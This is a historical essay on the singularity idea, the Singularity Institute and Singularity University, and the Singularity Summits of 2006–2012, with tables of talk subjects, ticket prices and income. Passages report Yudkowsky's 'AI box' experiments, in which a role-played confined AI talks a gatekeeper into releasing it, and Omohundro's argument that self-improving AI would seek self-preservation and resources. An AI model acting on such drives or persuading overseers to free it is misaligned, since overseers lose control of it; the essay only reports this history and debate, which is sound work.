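# Singularity Summits, Singularity University and the public career of the singularity idea

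## The word, the people and the organisations

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence or technical progress transforms human life beyond recognition. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and for decades afterwards the idea interested mostly science fiction writers and a few computer scientists. Between 2006 and 2015 it gained a yearly conference, a school in Silicon Valley, magazine covers, documentaries, a philosophical literature and a Hollywood film. Two organisations with confusingly similar names did much to bring this about. The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit that came to worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), while Singularity University was a business that taught students and executives about new technology.

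### Three senses of the word

People who used the word "singularity" often meant different things by it. Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, sorted the meanings into three schools of thought, which he named the Intelligence Explosion, the Event Horizon and Accelerating Change. For each school he stated a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" able to outdo people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Yudkowsky's core claim is that this closes a loop, because intelligence has always been the source of technology and now technology would raise intelligence.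 His strong claim likens the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to only 0.9 others, the chain would die out after about ten improvements in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If the number were above 1, the chain would grow until it met a physical limit. Yudkowsky did not estimate the actual number. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that Yudkowsky told a conference audience that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

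In the Event Horizon sense of the word, the singularity is the point past which prediction fails. The name refers to the boundary of a black hole, which no outside observer can see past. The idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), argued that once minds greater than human exist, people must throw away their present models of the world. He thought novelists had felt this early, because those who seriously tried to extrapolate technology ran into "an opaque wall across the future". In Yudkowsky's strong version, nobody can foresee what a cleverer mind will do, just as you cannot know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you play as well as it does. Vinge named four ways such a mind might arise (computers, large networks, close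 links between people and machines, and biology) and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Progress in hardware would then level off, and nothing would ever "wake up".

Accelerating change is the sense of "singularity" that reached the largest public. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through, whereas technological progress builds on itself and speeds up. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict when a technology will cross some threshold. Kurzweil (2005) argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade,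 so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that speed add up to 20,460 years of progress.

That whole sum depends on the doubling. As evidence, Kurzweil graphed milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and showed the gaps between them shrinking steadily. To answer the suspicion that he had chosen events to fit his claim, he plotted fifteen lists compiled by other people, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and got much the same line. This addresses his personal bias but perhaps not a more general one. People remember the recent past in more detail than the remote past, so a list drawn up in almost any century would probably show milestones becoming more frequent towards its own date.

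Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That prediction contradicts both the claim that the future is unpredictable and the claim that minds working at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than Moore's Law predicts.

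Kurzweil accepted one sense of "singularity" and rejected another. He built his book on smooth exponential growth, but he did not accept that the horizon is opaque. He found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond it, and reasoned that physicists draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. Yudkowsky also had to reject the strong horizon claim, because his Institute hoped to design AI whose goals would remain good for people. Choosing a machine's goals is pointless if nobody can foresee anything about its later conduct.

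In practice, people mixed these senses. On the website for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, one short answer describes both machines that redesign themselves ever faster and technical progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and a later answer explains the name by reference to the event horizon. Yudkowsky complained about this mixture, which he called "Singularity paste", and about a fourth meaning that newspaper readers were inventing, in which some nerds expected something huge but unspecified and the whole idea was a religion for geeks. The schools also differed in mood, as their quotations from Good show. Good had written that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge included the proviso when he quoted Good in 1993, but the epigraph in Kurzweil's book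 stops just before it.

### The people

Ray Kurzweil was an American inventor who began to model technological trends in the 1970s because he had noticed that most inventions fail through bad timing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (September 2005), he defined the singularity as a future period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", and dated it to 2045. By then, he calculated, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a commentary from a group that studies AI forecasts, found the choice of 2045 hard to justify, because it is unclear why a transformation would require a factor of a billion, or why the events Kurzweil predicted for the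 early 2030s would not already amount to one. He seems to have chosen the date from a curve that has no special feature at that point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen. He became the Singularity Institute's main thinker, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a website about rationality where the Institute found many recruits. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, was the Institute's best-known early patron. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, sat with Thiel on its board of advisers and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, a book about intellects that greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every field and the danger they might pose. Michael Vassar was the Institute's president from 2009 to 2012. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November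 and ran the organisation until 2015. Peter Diamandis, who had started the X Prize Foundation to offer prizes for feats such as private spaceflight, co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

### The Singularity Institute before 2006

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence grew out of mailing lists. In the 1990s transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds, argued on an email list called Extropians, where Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the steps that followed. Yudkowsky launched a list for "Singularitarians" in March 1999. On 1 January 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three lists, and in February he sent the first message on another, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". He, Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded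 the Institute in July 2000.

On its tax forms, the Institute gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2001 it began work on a programming language, Flare, to help build one. Yudkowsky had at first seen little need for caution. He reasoned that if real moral values exist, a superintelligence will probably discover them, and if none exist, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than the present one. He concluded that it should be built in either case. Between 2000 and 2003 he abandoned the first part of this argument, having decided that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality and could pursue terrible goals.

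The change showed in what the Institute produced. In June 2001 it published "Creating Friendly AI". Friendly AI was its name for AI designed so that its goals remain good for people. It cancelled Flare in 2003. Yudkowsky also tested whether people could keep a dangerous machine confined, which Vinge had already called impractical. In his "AI box" experiments, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. He succeeded in the first three, two in 2002 and one in 2005. Three conversations among acquaintances who shared his interests are weak evidence about real machines, but the results fitted the Institute's new view that an AI's goals mattered more than its confinement.

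The Institute still aimed to build AI after it began to fear the technology. Its tax forms listed creating a Friendly AI as its mission through 2006. In 2007 the wording broadened to include a research community for safe AI, and as late as 2013 it still allowed for building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

By then, the people who would attend the first conferences were already meeting in person. The Institute sponsored TransVision, the yearly gathering of the World Transhumanist Association, in 2004 and in 2005, when it took place in Caracas. The Institute's staff also spoke at Stanford and at a life extension conference in 2005. In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, close to technology companies and their money. That December, Thiel began matching donations to it, up to a total of $100,000.

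### Singularity University was a separate body

Kurzweil and Diamandis announced Singularity University in 2009, nine years after the Institute's founding. It was never an accredited university, but sold courses and events about what it called exponential technologies, meaning fields said to improve at a steady percentage rate, such as computing and gene sequencing. The Institute raised donations, wrote papers about AI and, from 2006 to 2012, ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference whose speakers also covered many topics outside the Institute's own concerns.

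The announcement revived the old confusion. Michael Anissimov, who had handled the Institute's public advocacy, objected that rival schools were using the same word and that it had lost any useful meaning as a result, according to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the Institute, went further in *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a guide for outsiders. He wrote that the two organisations had almost nothing in common except the word, and that the University's courses had little to do with the singularity even as Kurzweil defined it. A reader objected that if the singularity means accelerating change, teaching people to contribute to it is singularity work. Fox replied that Kurzweil wrote about a future moment of blindingly fast change while the University taught the comparatively slow present, though he allowed that the word could now cover both.

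### Dates from 2005 to 2015

- **February 2005:** The Singularity Institute moves to the San Francisco Bay Area.
- **September 2005:** Viking publishes Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **May 2006:** The first Singularity Summit takes place at Stanford University.
- **September 2007:** The second Summit meets in San Francisco. Yudkowsky publishes his division into three schools.
- **Early 2009:** Kurzweil and Diamandis announce Singularity University. Vassar becomes president of the Institute.
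- **October 2009:** The Summit moves to New York, where the speakers include David Chalmers, a philosopher who would soon publish his own analysis of the intelligence explosion.
- **February 2011:** *Time* magazine runs a long article on Kurzweil's 2045 date.
- **November 2011:** Muehlhauser becomes the Institute's executive director.
- **October 2012:** The Institute holds its last Summit, in San Francisco.
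- **December 2012:** Singularity University announces that it has bought the Summit.
- **January 2013:** The Institute renames itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- **April 2013:** MIRI announces that it will do less public outreach and more mathematical research.
- **2014:** The film *Transcendence* reaches cinemas, and Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** Nate Soares succeeds Muehlhauser at MIRI.

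### The surviving records

Much of the evidence for these years is promotional. On his website, for instance, Kurzweil claimed that he had been making accurate predictions for over twenty years. Pages like this are good evidence of what the organisers wanted the public to believe. Journalists were more independent and recorded dissent that organisers had less reason to publicise, but they wrote quickly and condensed their material. Writing for *Reason* magazine, Bailey credited the idea of the singularity to Vinge in the 1970s, although Vinge had pointed to von Neumann as an earlier source. Bailey ended his article by urging readers to support the Institute. The science writer John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that an interview in 2008 had gone badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple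 of Kurzweil.

Recollections have the opposite fault, because their writers knew the people well but also knew how things had turned out. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later funded MIRI, described the founding mission of 2000 as to "help humanity prepare" for advanced machine intelligence. That is much milder than the plan in the tax forms, which was to create such an intelligence. Even a simple fact such as Kurzweil's seat on the Institute's board is hard to settle. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of a Wikipedia entry, lists him as a director. Fox took the dates of his service from Wikipedia. A commenter who had read the board's minutes, but had not been there himself, then told Fox that because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil had not known for most of that time that he was a member.

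## What the conference programmes show about the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Summit took place seven times between May 2006 and October 2012. *Singularity Summit*, a web page from MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was later named, lists the speakers and talk titles and links to many recordings. The early titles stay close to the question of what would happen if people created minds greater than their own. By 2012 the programme also included talks on personal genomics, viruses and the history of violence.

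### Seven meetings

The first Summit was a free one-day event in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium on Saturday, 13 May 2006. The organisers promised a look at the future of "superintelligence". Kurzweil gave the keynote, followed by Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The other speakers included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had recently won a race for driverless cars.

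In September 2007 the Summit moved to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco and grew to two days. Its title was "AI and the Future of Humanity", according to a news report reproduced in Rants from the Rookery's *I think I saw this movie* (2007). Mediamatic's advance notice, *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), included the question "How close is AI?" and an acknowledgement that people had been making similar predictions for fifty years. The 2008 meeting took place in San Jose, with Vinge, Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner, and Diamandis, who announced Singularity University a few months later.

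The organisers held the 2009 summit at the 92nd Street Y in New York, with the theme "Thinking About Thinking". Their press release for the Singularity Summit (2009) described a conference on "increasing intelligence and accelerating change", which mixed two senses of the word "singularity". The speakers in San Francisco in 2010 included many biologists and brain scientists, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the magician and well-known debunker James Randi. The 2011 summit, again in New York, gave much attention to Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year. One of its builders spoke, as did Ken Jennings, a champion it had beaten.

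The last Summit, at San Francisco's Masonic Center, had two themes, "Minds and Machines" and "Emerging Technologies and Science", as Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14* (2012) announced. Its best-known speakers were the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker and the animal scientist Temple Grandin. Melbourne hosted offshoots from 2010 to 2012, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke at one on "The Emerging Global Mind, Cooperation, and Compassion", according to Self-Aware Systems.

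### Who founded the Summit

MIRI's page credits MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the Summit. This account is retrospective, since it uses a name that the Institute adopted only in January 2013 and calls the Summit a joint production with Singularity University, which had bought it in December 2012.

In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the summit's April press release to the Extropians mailing list. The release names Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relationship between people and computers, as the host. It lists the Singularity Institute as one of six co-sponsors, alongside Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a design studio, a student transhumanist club and a biotechnology company.

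In Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a writer on longevity called the Institute the "principal driving force" behind the event. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, wrote back that this was "partially accurate", but that the summit was a Stanford event organised by the Symbolic Systems Program, not an Institute event.

Emerson was right about formal responsibility, but the Institute was also closely involved. The same press release lists him as the first press contact, and he moderated the day with Thiel. He had a reason to stress Stanford's part, since a university host probably reassured speakers who had never heard of a small nonprofit. From 2007 the Institute's role was clear, and Bailey named it as the convener. The later credit to the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel is therefore fair to the series as a whole, but it omits the university programme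 that hosted the first meeting.

### A count of the talks

In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox claimed the Summit was "always off-topic" for the Singularity Institute. He said speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, while the Institute's few representatives often strayed from the intelligence explosion into rationality and scientific method. MIRI's list makes it possible to test his claim.

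The list has 148 entries. Excluding introductions, panels, debates, conversations and sessions with no stated subject leaves 126 talks. The table below counts each talk once, under the main subject of its title. Where a title is unclear, the classification is based on the organisers' description, a transcript or a witness's account. "AI risk" covers the dangers, ethics and control of advanced AI. Talks split about equally between AI risk and another subject count as AI risk, which favours the Institute. "Forecasting" covers general talks on whether or when a singularity will happen, as well as talks on broad social questions.

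| Subject | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Building AI and robots | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 27 |
| Brain science and enhancement | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Longevity and regeneration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Other technology and science | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
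| Economics, forecasting and society | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 31 |
| Rationality and scientific method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **All talks** | **11** | **19** | **13** | **26** | **20** | **23** | **14** | **126** |

Fox's "always" is too strong, though his description is fair from 2008 onwards. At the first two Summits, 10 of the 30 talks dealt with AI risk, a large share for a public conference at a time when hardly any academics studied the subject. Over the next five years, 7 of the 96 talks did, and none of those were in 2008.

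Some of these placings are debatable. Hofstadter's 2006 talk, for example, counts as forecasting because the organisers billed it as about the likelihood of our "being eclipsed" by superhuman minds, but being eclipsed is also a danger. Moving the eight most doubtful talks into AI risk, four from the first two years and four from later, would still leave a drop, from 14 out of 30 talks to 11 out of 96.

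Counting talks on how to build intelligent machines as on topic changes the result more. Such talks bore directly on the Institute's mission in 2006, when it still officially aimed to create a Friendly AI. With them included, the share is 16 out of 30 for the first two Summits and 28 out of 96 afterwards.

Fox was right that the Institute's own people did not always speak about AI risk, its central concern. Yudkowsky, Vassar, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, gave ten of the 126 talks between them, and six of those were about AI risk. The other four included Vassar's "The Darwinian method" and Yudkowsky's "Simplified humanism and positive futurism". Outsiders gave eleven of the seventeen talks on AI risk.

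### Breadth as a policy

The economist Robin Hanson noticed the imbalance in 2009, when he was due to speak at the New York summit. After reading the programme, he wrote *Singularity PR Dupes?* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He expected that only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Salamon would argue directly for the disputed claims, and that only he would disagree, in passing. The other distinguished guests would give their usual talks. Hanson suspected that the organisers hoped to "gain credibility for their claims" by placing these guests beside speakers who made them.

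One of the organisers replied in the comments at Overcoming Bias that agreeing to speak implied little or no agreement with the claims. He said it did imply, "very strongly", that the organisers had enough status to ask for the attention of people at that level. He thought such association was necessary, though not sufficient, for making an issue mainstream. His reply answers the charge that the guests were endorsing the singularity, but it concedes Hanson's main point, since the organisers wanted, in part, to gain status from their guests.

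Michael Anissimov, who organised the final Summit, in 2012, told the website io9 that the team had tried harder that year to find speakers from many disciplines, while still focusing on AI, biotechnology and the longer-term future (Gizmodo, 2012). Some supporters disliked the result. One donor, commenting on Fox's essay, called it bizarre that the Institute had been giving stage time to people who did not really agree with it.

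### Critics and believers in 2006

Yudkowsky, a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, called his talk at Stanford "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion". According to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), he began with the concept of intelligence, then discussed an AI that could improve itself by rewriting its source code. The organisers printed a question beside his name about how to shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity, which presupposes that such an explosion can happen.

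In IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. Human extinction is as bad as a risk can get on the first two measures, so even a small probability of it deserves attention.

Outsiders found it hard to tell whether the Institute feared the singularity or wanted it. In the comments on the longevity blog that Emerson had corrected, a reader named Kip Werking pointed to a "curious tension" between the Institute's pessimism and its enthusiasm, and asked why it would hurry along an event so likely to go wrong. Emerson replied that the aim was to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and to build it only if it was. Werking then quoted the Institute's website, which still said its purpose was "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson conceded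 that some of the site was four or five years out of date. Yudkowsky had changed his mind by 2003, but the Institute had evidently not updated all of its public material by the time of the first Summit.

Hofstadter, who had published philosophical reservations about Kurzweil's ideas some years before, called his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". A blogger who attended and wrote *Is the singularity near?* for Science and Reason thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion, and came away agreeing. The blogger rated Kurzweil among the most rigorous speakers that day but could not see much science in his ideas. He also valued Thrun's account of the driverless car because it showed what AI could do at the time, though Thrun said little about the singularity.

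Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, was the most thorough opponent on the programme. He gave his talk, "Being good enough", from Maine through a two-way, life-size 3D video display. Shortly before the event, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, summed up McKibben's position in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) as a total prohibition of the radical new technologies. Hibbard thought a ban would be shameful, because the technologies could greatly improve people's lives, and politically impossible.

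Hibbard complained that nobody on the programme would argue for the large middle ground. McKibben wanted to stop the technology, while Yudkowsky, as Hibbard read him, had contempt for regulation and hoped that the Institute would build a friendly AI before governments could react. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate intelligent machines, with treaties for intelligent weapons like those for nuclear ones, and he expected this to work only if a broad public movement supported it. He suggested inviting James Hughes, a transhumanist who favoured public control of technology, and Hughes spoke the next year. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes 2007), he called greater-than-human machine minds very likely within fifty years and asked what steps would stop them from threatening everyone else. Bailey reported that one idea Hughes raised was to treat AI like nuclear weapons and let only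 governments own it.

### The debate of 2007

The 2007 Summit had the most AI risk talks of any year, and it also had well-qualified sceptics. Rodney Brooks, a professor of robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called his keynote "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". He accepted the Singularity Institute's definition, the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and said that he was talking about "when", not "if", but he objected to how people pictured it. *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007), a science fiction blogger's account with long quotations, reports his argument. Brooks said that Hollywood films add one new thing to the world as it is, whereas the real world will have changed a great deal by the time such a machine exists.

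Brooks compared modern forecasters to the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783 and could not have guessed that people would one day worry about aircraft noise. By the time of a singularity, he said, many people might have brain implants, and there might be no clear line between "us" and "them". Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, reports that Brooks thought a powerful AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as a Boeing 747 in somebody's back garden. Brooks also raised the possibility that people are not clever enough to build one.

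This seriously challenges the idea of a sudden takeover by a single machine but does not rule it out, because change could be gradual before the first self-improving machine and very fast afterwards. The balloon analogy also suggests that detailed plans for controlling future AI may prove as irrelevant as detailed fears of it.

Omohundro's talk began where Brooks's doubts left off, with a system that can improve itself. As Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, puts it, he wanted to describe the "nature" of such a system in the sense of "human nature". Bailey's report gives the argument. A self-improving AI would come to behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, and from this Omohundro derived four drives:

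- **Efficiency:** The AI would get as much as possible out of its resources.
- **Self-preservation:** It would protect its goals, for example by keeping spare copies of itself.
- **Acquisition:** It would seek more resources, which could bring it into competition with people.
- **Creativity:** It would look for new ways to satisfy its goals.

Omohundro argued that a machine would seek resources and survival even if nobody gave it a hostile goal, because both are useful for almost any aim. He proposed teaching AI the highest human values, such as love, compassion and beauty, but this remedy was much vaguer than his account of the problem.

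Other speakers asked whose values those should be. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, argued that fixed rules would become outdated, and invited the audience to apply the Code of Hammurabi to the Enron fraud. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a powerful AI built with the ancient Greeks' values would have ruled out a civilisation that abolished slavery and gave women rights. Hall preferred something like a conscience, which people can extend to new cases, together with source code open to inspection. He was also impressed by Hanson's remark that humanity already lives with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and survives partly because outsiders audit their books.

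Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether change was accelerating. He agreed that forecasters sometimes expect too little. In a 1986 novel, Arthur C. Clarke imagined that searching a few billion pages would still take tens of seconds 1,500 years in the future, and Google had far surpassed that within twenty years. But Norvig pointed out that global economic output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and that the rise in life expectancy was not accelerating either. Kurzweil, who joined by video, replied that his claim was about information technology, and that output figures omit improvements in quality. An Apple II had cost $2,275 in 1977, while a far better iMac now cost $1,149.

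Kurzweil's first reply narrows his claim considerably, since transforming all human life takes more than cheap computing. His second reply shows at most that the true growth rate is higher than the official one. Growth that looks steady in the official figures would be accelerating only if the unmeasured improvement were also getting larger over time, which one price comparison cannot establish.

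Peter Voss, the founder of an AI company, made the most confident forecast of the weekend. He expected AI "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and quite likely in less than five. The ten years ended in 2017, and no machine of the kind he meant had been built.

### Economists and an early date with paradise

The talks at the 2008 Summit in San Jose turned to how people would respond to the singularity. dw2blog's *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) reports that Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, expected robots to take over the work of waitresses, shop assistants, drivers and teachers. The economist James Miller argued that belief in a coming singularity would change behaviour well before any singularity arrived. People who thought the world might become something like a paradise within 20 or 30 years would take much more care to stay alive. More of them would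 pay to have their bodies preserved at very low temperatures, because the wait for revival would look short. Miller's argument could be right even if Kurzweil's dates are wrong. John Horgan debated the singularity with Kurzweil on stage at the same Summit.

Hanson returned in 2012, at the Institute's last Summit, with "Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds". In his 2009 post, he had explained that he thought smarter-than-human machines were likely in roughly fifty to two hundred years, but that engineers would probably first learn to copy individual human brains into computers. He expected these copies to create an economic era of their own, and thought social scientists could work out a good deal about it in advance. He considered the Institute's central scenario, in which a single machine takes over everything and then drifts away from its original values, extremely unlikely, because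 most experience of economic and technical innovation suggests otherwise. He did allow that a few powerful insights could put one team far ahead, and he agreed that some people should work on giving machines stable values.

### The programme and the room

Talk titles are a poor guide to what speakers said. When Hanson read the 2009 programme before the summit, he did not count the philosopher David Chalmers among those who would address the disputed claims. But press reports collected in Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) describe Chalmers proposing to raise AI inside a sealed simulation so that it could not escape.

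The order of the programme suggests that Kurzweil was due to present "The ubiquity and predictability of the exponential growth of information technology" at the end of the first day in New York. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of the movement, reported that he said he was not giving a formal talk, responded to the day's other speakers instead and ran twenty minutes over. When the reporter pressed him, Kurzweil held that the engineering work of copying a brain would teach people how intelligence works, but he did not explain why a copy made at a very low level should reveal the brain's higher-level structure, a question that still matters for brain emulation.

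Witnesses had their own biases. The same reporter admitted in *The New Atlantis* to skipping the second day's opening talks because they seemed "pretty peripheral to the Singularity", so this critic missed the talks that best support Fox's complaint. Singularity Hub, a website friendly to the subject, called the weekend "a resounding success". Reports of the applause for Kurzweil also differ. *The New Atlantis* described a few people trying and failing to start a standing ovation, while *Popular Science* described him waiting for one to die down. Both may be right, since he spoke twice.

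Even sympathetic witnesses could misreport a joke. Corwin remembered one about danger, in which Brooks imagined an AI that would think of humans as we think of chipmunks. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) records a joke about incompetence, in which somebody from the star Tau Ceti laughs at humans, who are the chipmunks because they are not clever enough to build an AI. The news agency report from the same morning quoted Brooks as saying "We and our world won't be us anymore", which sounds like a warning without his argument that the change would be gradual.

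The lists also contain clear mistakes. MIRI's omits the chemist Ned Seeman's 2009 talk on DNA, which is in the programme. Another index, the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, attributes a 2007 talk on superstition and forgetfulness to the ethicist Wendell Wallach. The live notes show that the speaker was Sam Adams of IBM, who was trying to build a program with the abilities of a three-year-old. Errors this small would barely change the table above.

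A larger gap concerns events away from the stage, as MIRI's list has no entry for any workshop. The organiser who answered Hanson in 2009 defended the word "dialog" in the publicity, but said it applied more to a workshop connected with the event than to "the Summit proper".

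## What attendance, income and donor records show

The Singularity Institute wanted the Summit to make more people aware of advanced AI and its dangers, and from 2008 it also hoped the event would raise money. Ticket announcements, tax returns and a later survey of donors help show how well it did. In the Summit's last four years, conference income was about a quarter of ticket and donation income combined, but the event seems to have earned little after costs. Most of the large donors who answered the survey had first come across the Institute through Yudkowsky's writing.

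### Prices and attendance

The first Summit was free. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a blogger who reported more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 on the waiting list. The blogger called Tyler Emerson "fabulous to work with", so the numbers may well have come from the organisers.

In 2007 the Institute charged $50 for two days, two lunches and a reception. Emerson (2007) explained in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that such events normally cost hundreds of dollars and that he wanted a large audience. Abate (2007) forecast more than 700 people in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, published in the *San Francisco Chronicle* the day before. Bailey, who attended, put the audience at "600 or so". But a commenter on *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Yudkowsky's notice of the next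 meeting, put the 2007 ticket sales at $50,000, which would mean 1,000 tickets. Some buyers may have stayed at home, or the commenter may have rounded the sum up.

By 2009 the price had risen tenfold. A weekend ticket cost $498 and more than 800 people came, according to Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, for *Forbes*. They included two hedge fund managers from London who considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. In 2010 the price rose as the date approached, according to McCabe (2010), in *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation*. A forum reader found a regular price of $585 in 2011. The attendance figures for the last two Summits are publicity forecasts in Helm (2011), *$100 off for Less Wrong Singularity Summit 2011 on Oct 15*, and RoboticsTomorrow (2012), *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open*.

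| Year | Price | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Free | More than 1,800 seats filled | Fight Aging! |
| 2007 | $50 | About 600; more than 700 expected | Price: Emerson; people: Bailey, Abate |
| 2008 | Paid, amount unknown | Unknown | *Singularity Summit 2008* |
| 2009 | $498 | More than 800 | Myers |
| 2010 | $485 to $685 | Unknown; the hall had 1,100 seats | McCabe |
| 2011 | $585 | More than 700 expected | Price: forum reader; people: Helm |
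| 2012 | Unknown | More than 800 expected | RoboticsTomorrow |

MIRI claimed on its web page that the Summit "regularly" attracted over 800 people. The figures for 2006 and 2009 support this, but those for 2007 do not, and the Institute advertised only "over 700" for 2011. The free Summit drew roughly twice the audience of the $498 one, so the Institute probably reached fewer people by raising the price.

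### Income from the conference

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the earlier Summits had been "media successes" but had not succeeded as fundraisers. The commenter on his notice said that the Institute and its sponsors had paid the whole $110,000 cost of the first one. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the Institute's tax returns, puts the cost of the second at $101,577, about twice the reported ticket sales. The study wrongly describes the Summit as free until 2008, but its figures come from the returns.

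The returns list Summit income under "program services", and *SIAI* found that this line contained nothing else up to 2009. A forum comment on the 2009 return gives $194,686 from the conference and $432,139 in gifts. ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns lists the 2009 return under *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* but doesn't extract its figures. The Institute's gross receipts for that year support the comment. Amy Willey, its chief operating officer, told the charity evaluator GiveWell that they were $631,794 (Karnofsky 2011), only $4,969 more than the comment's combined total of $626,825.

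The table combines that comment with ProPublica's figures for the following years.

| Year | Summit income | Donations | Summit's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $194,686 | $432,139 | 31% |
| 2010 | $158,891 | $756,002 | 17% |
| 2011 | $282,134 | $664,211 | 30% |
| 2012 | $295,086 | $1,006,055 | 23% |

The last row omits $332,324 from asset sales in the year the Institute sold the Summit. Programme income fell to $1,203 in 2013, which suggests the conference had supplied nearly all of it. The 2012 figure may also include some workshop fees, because the Institute was still housing the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches decision-making.

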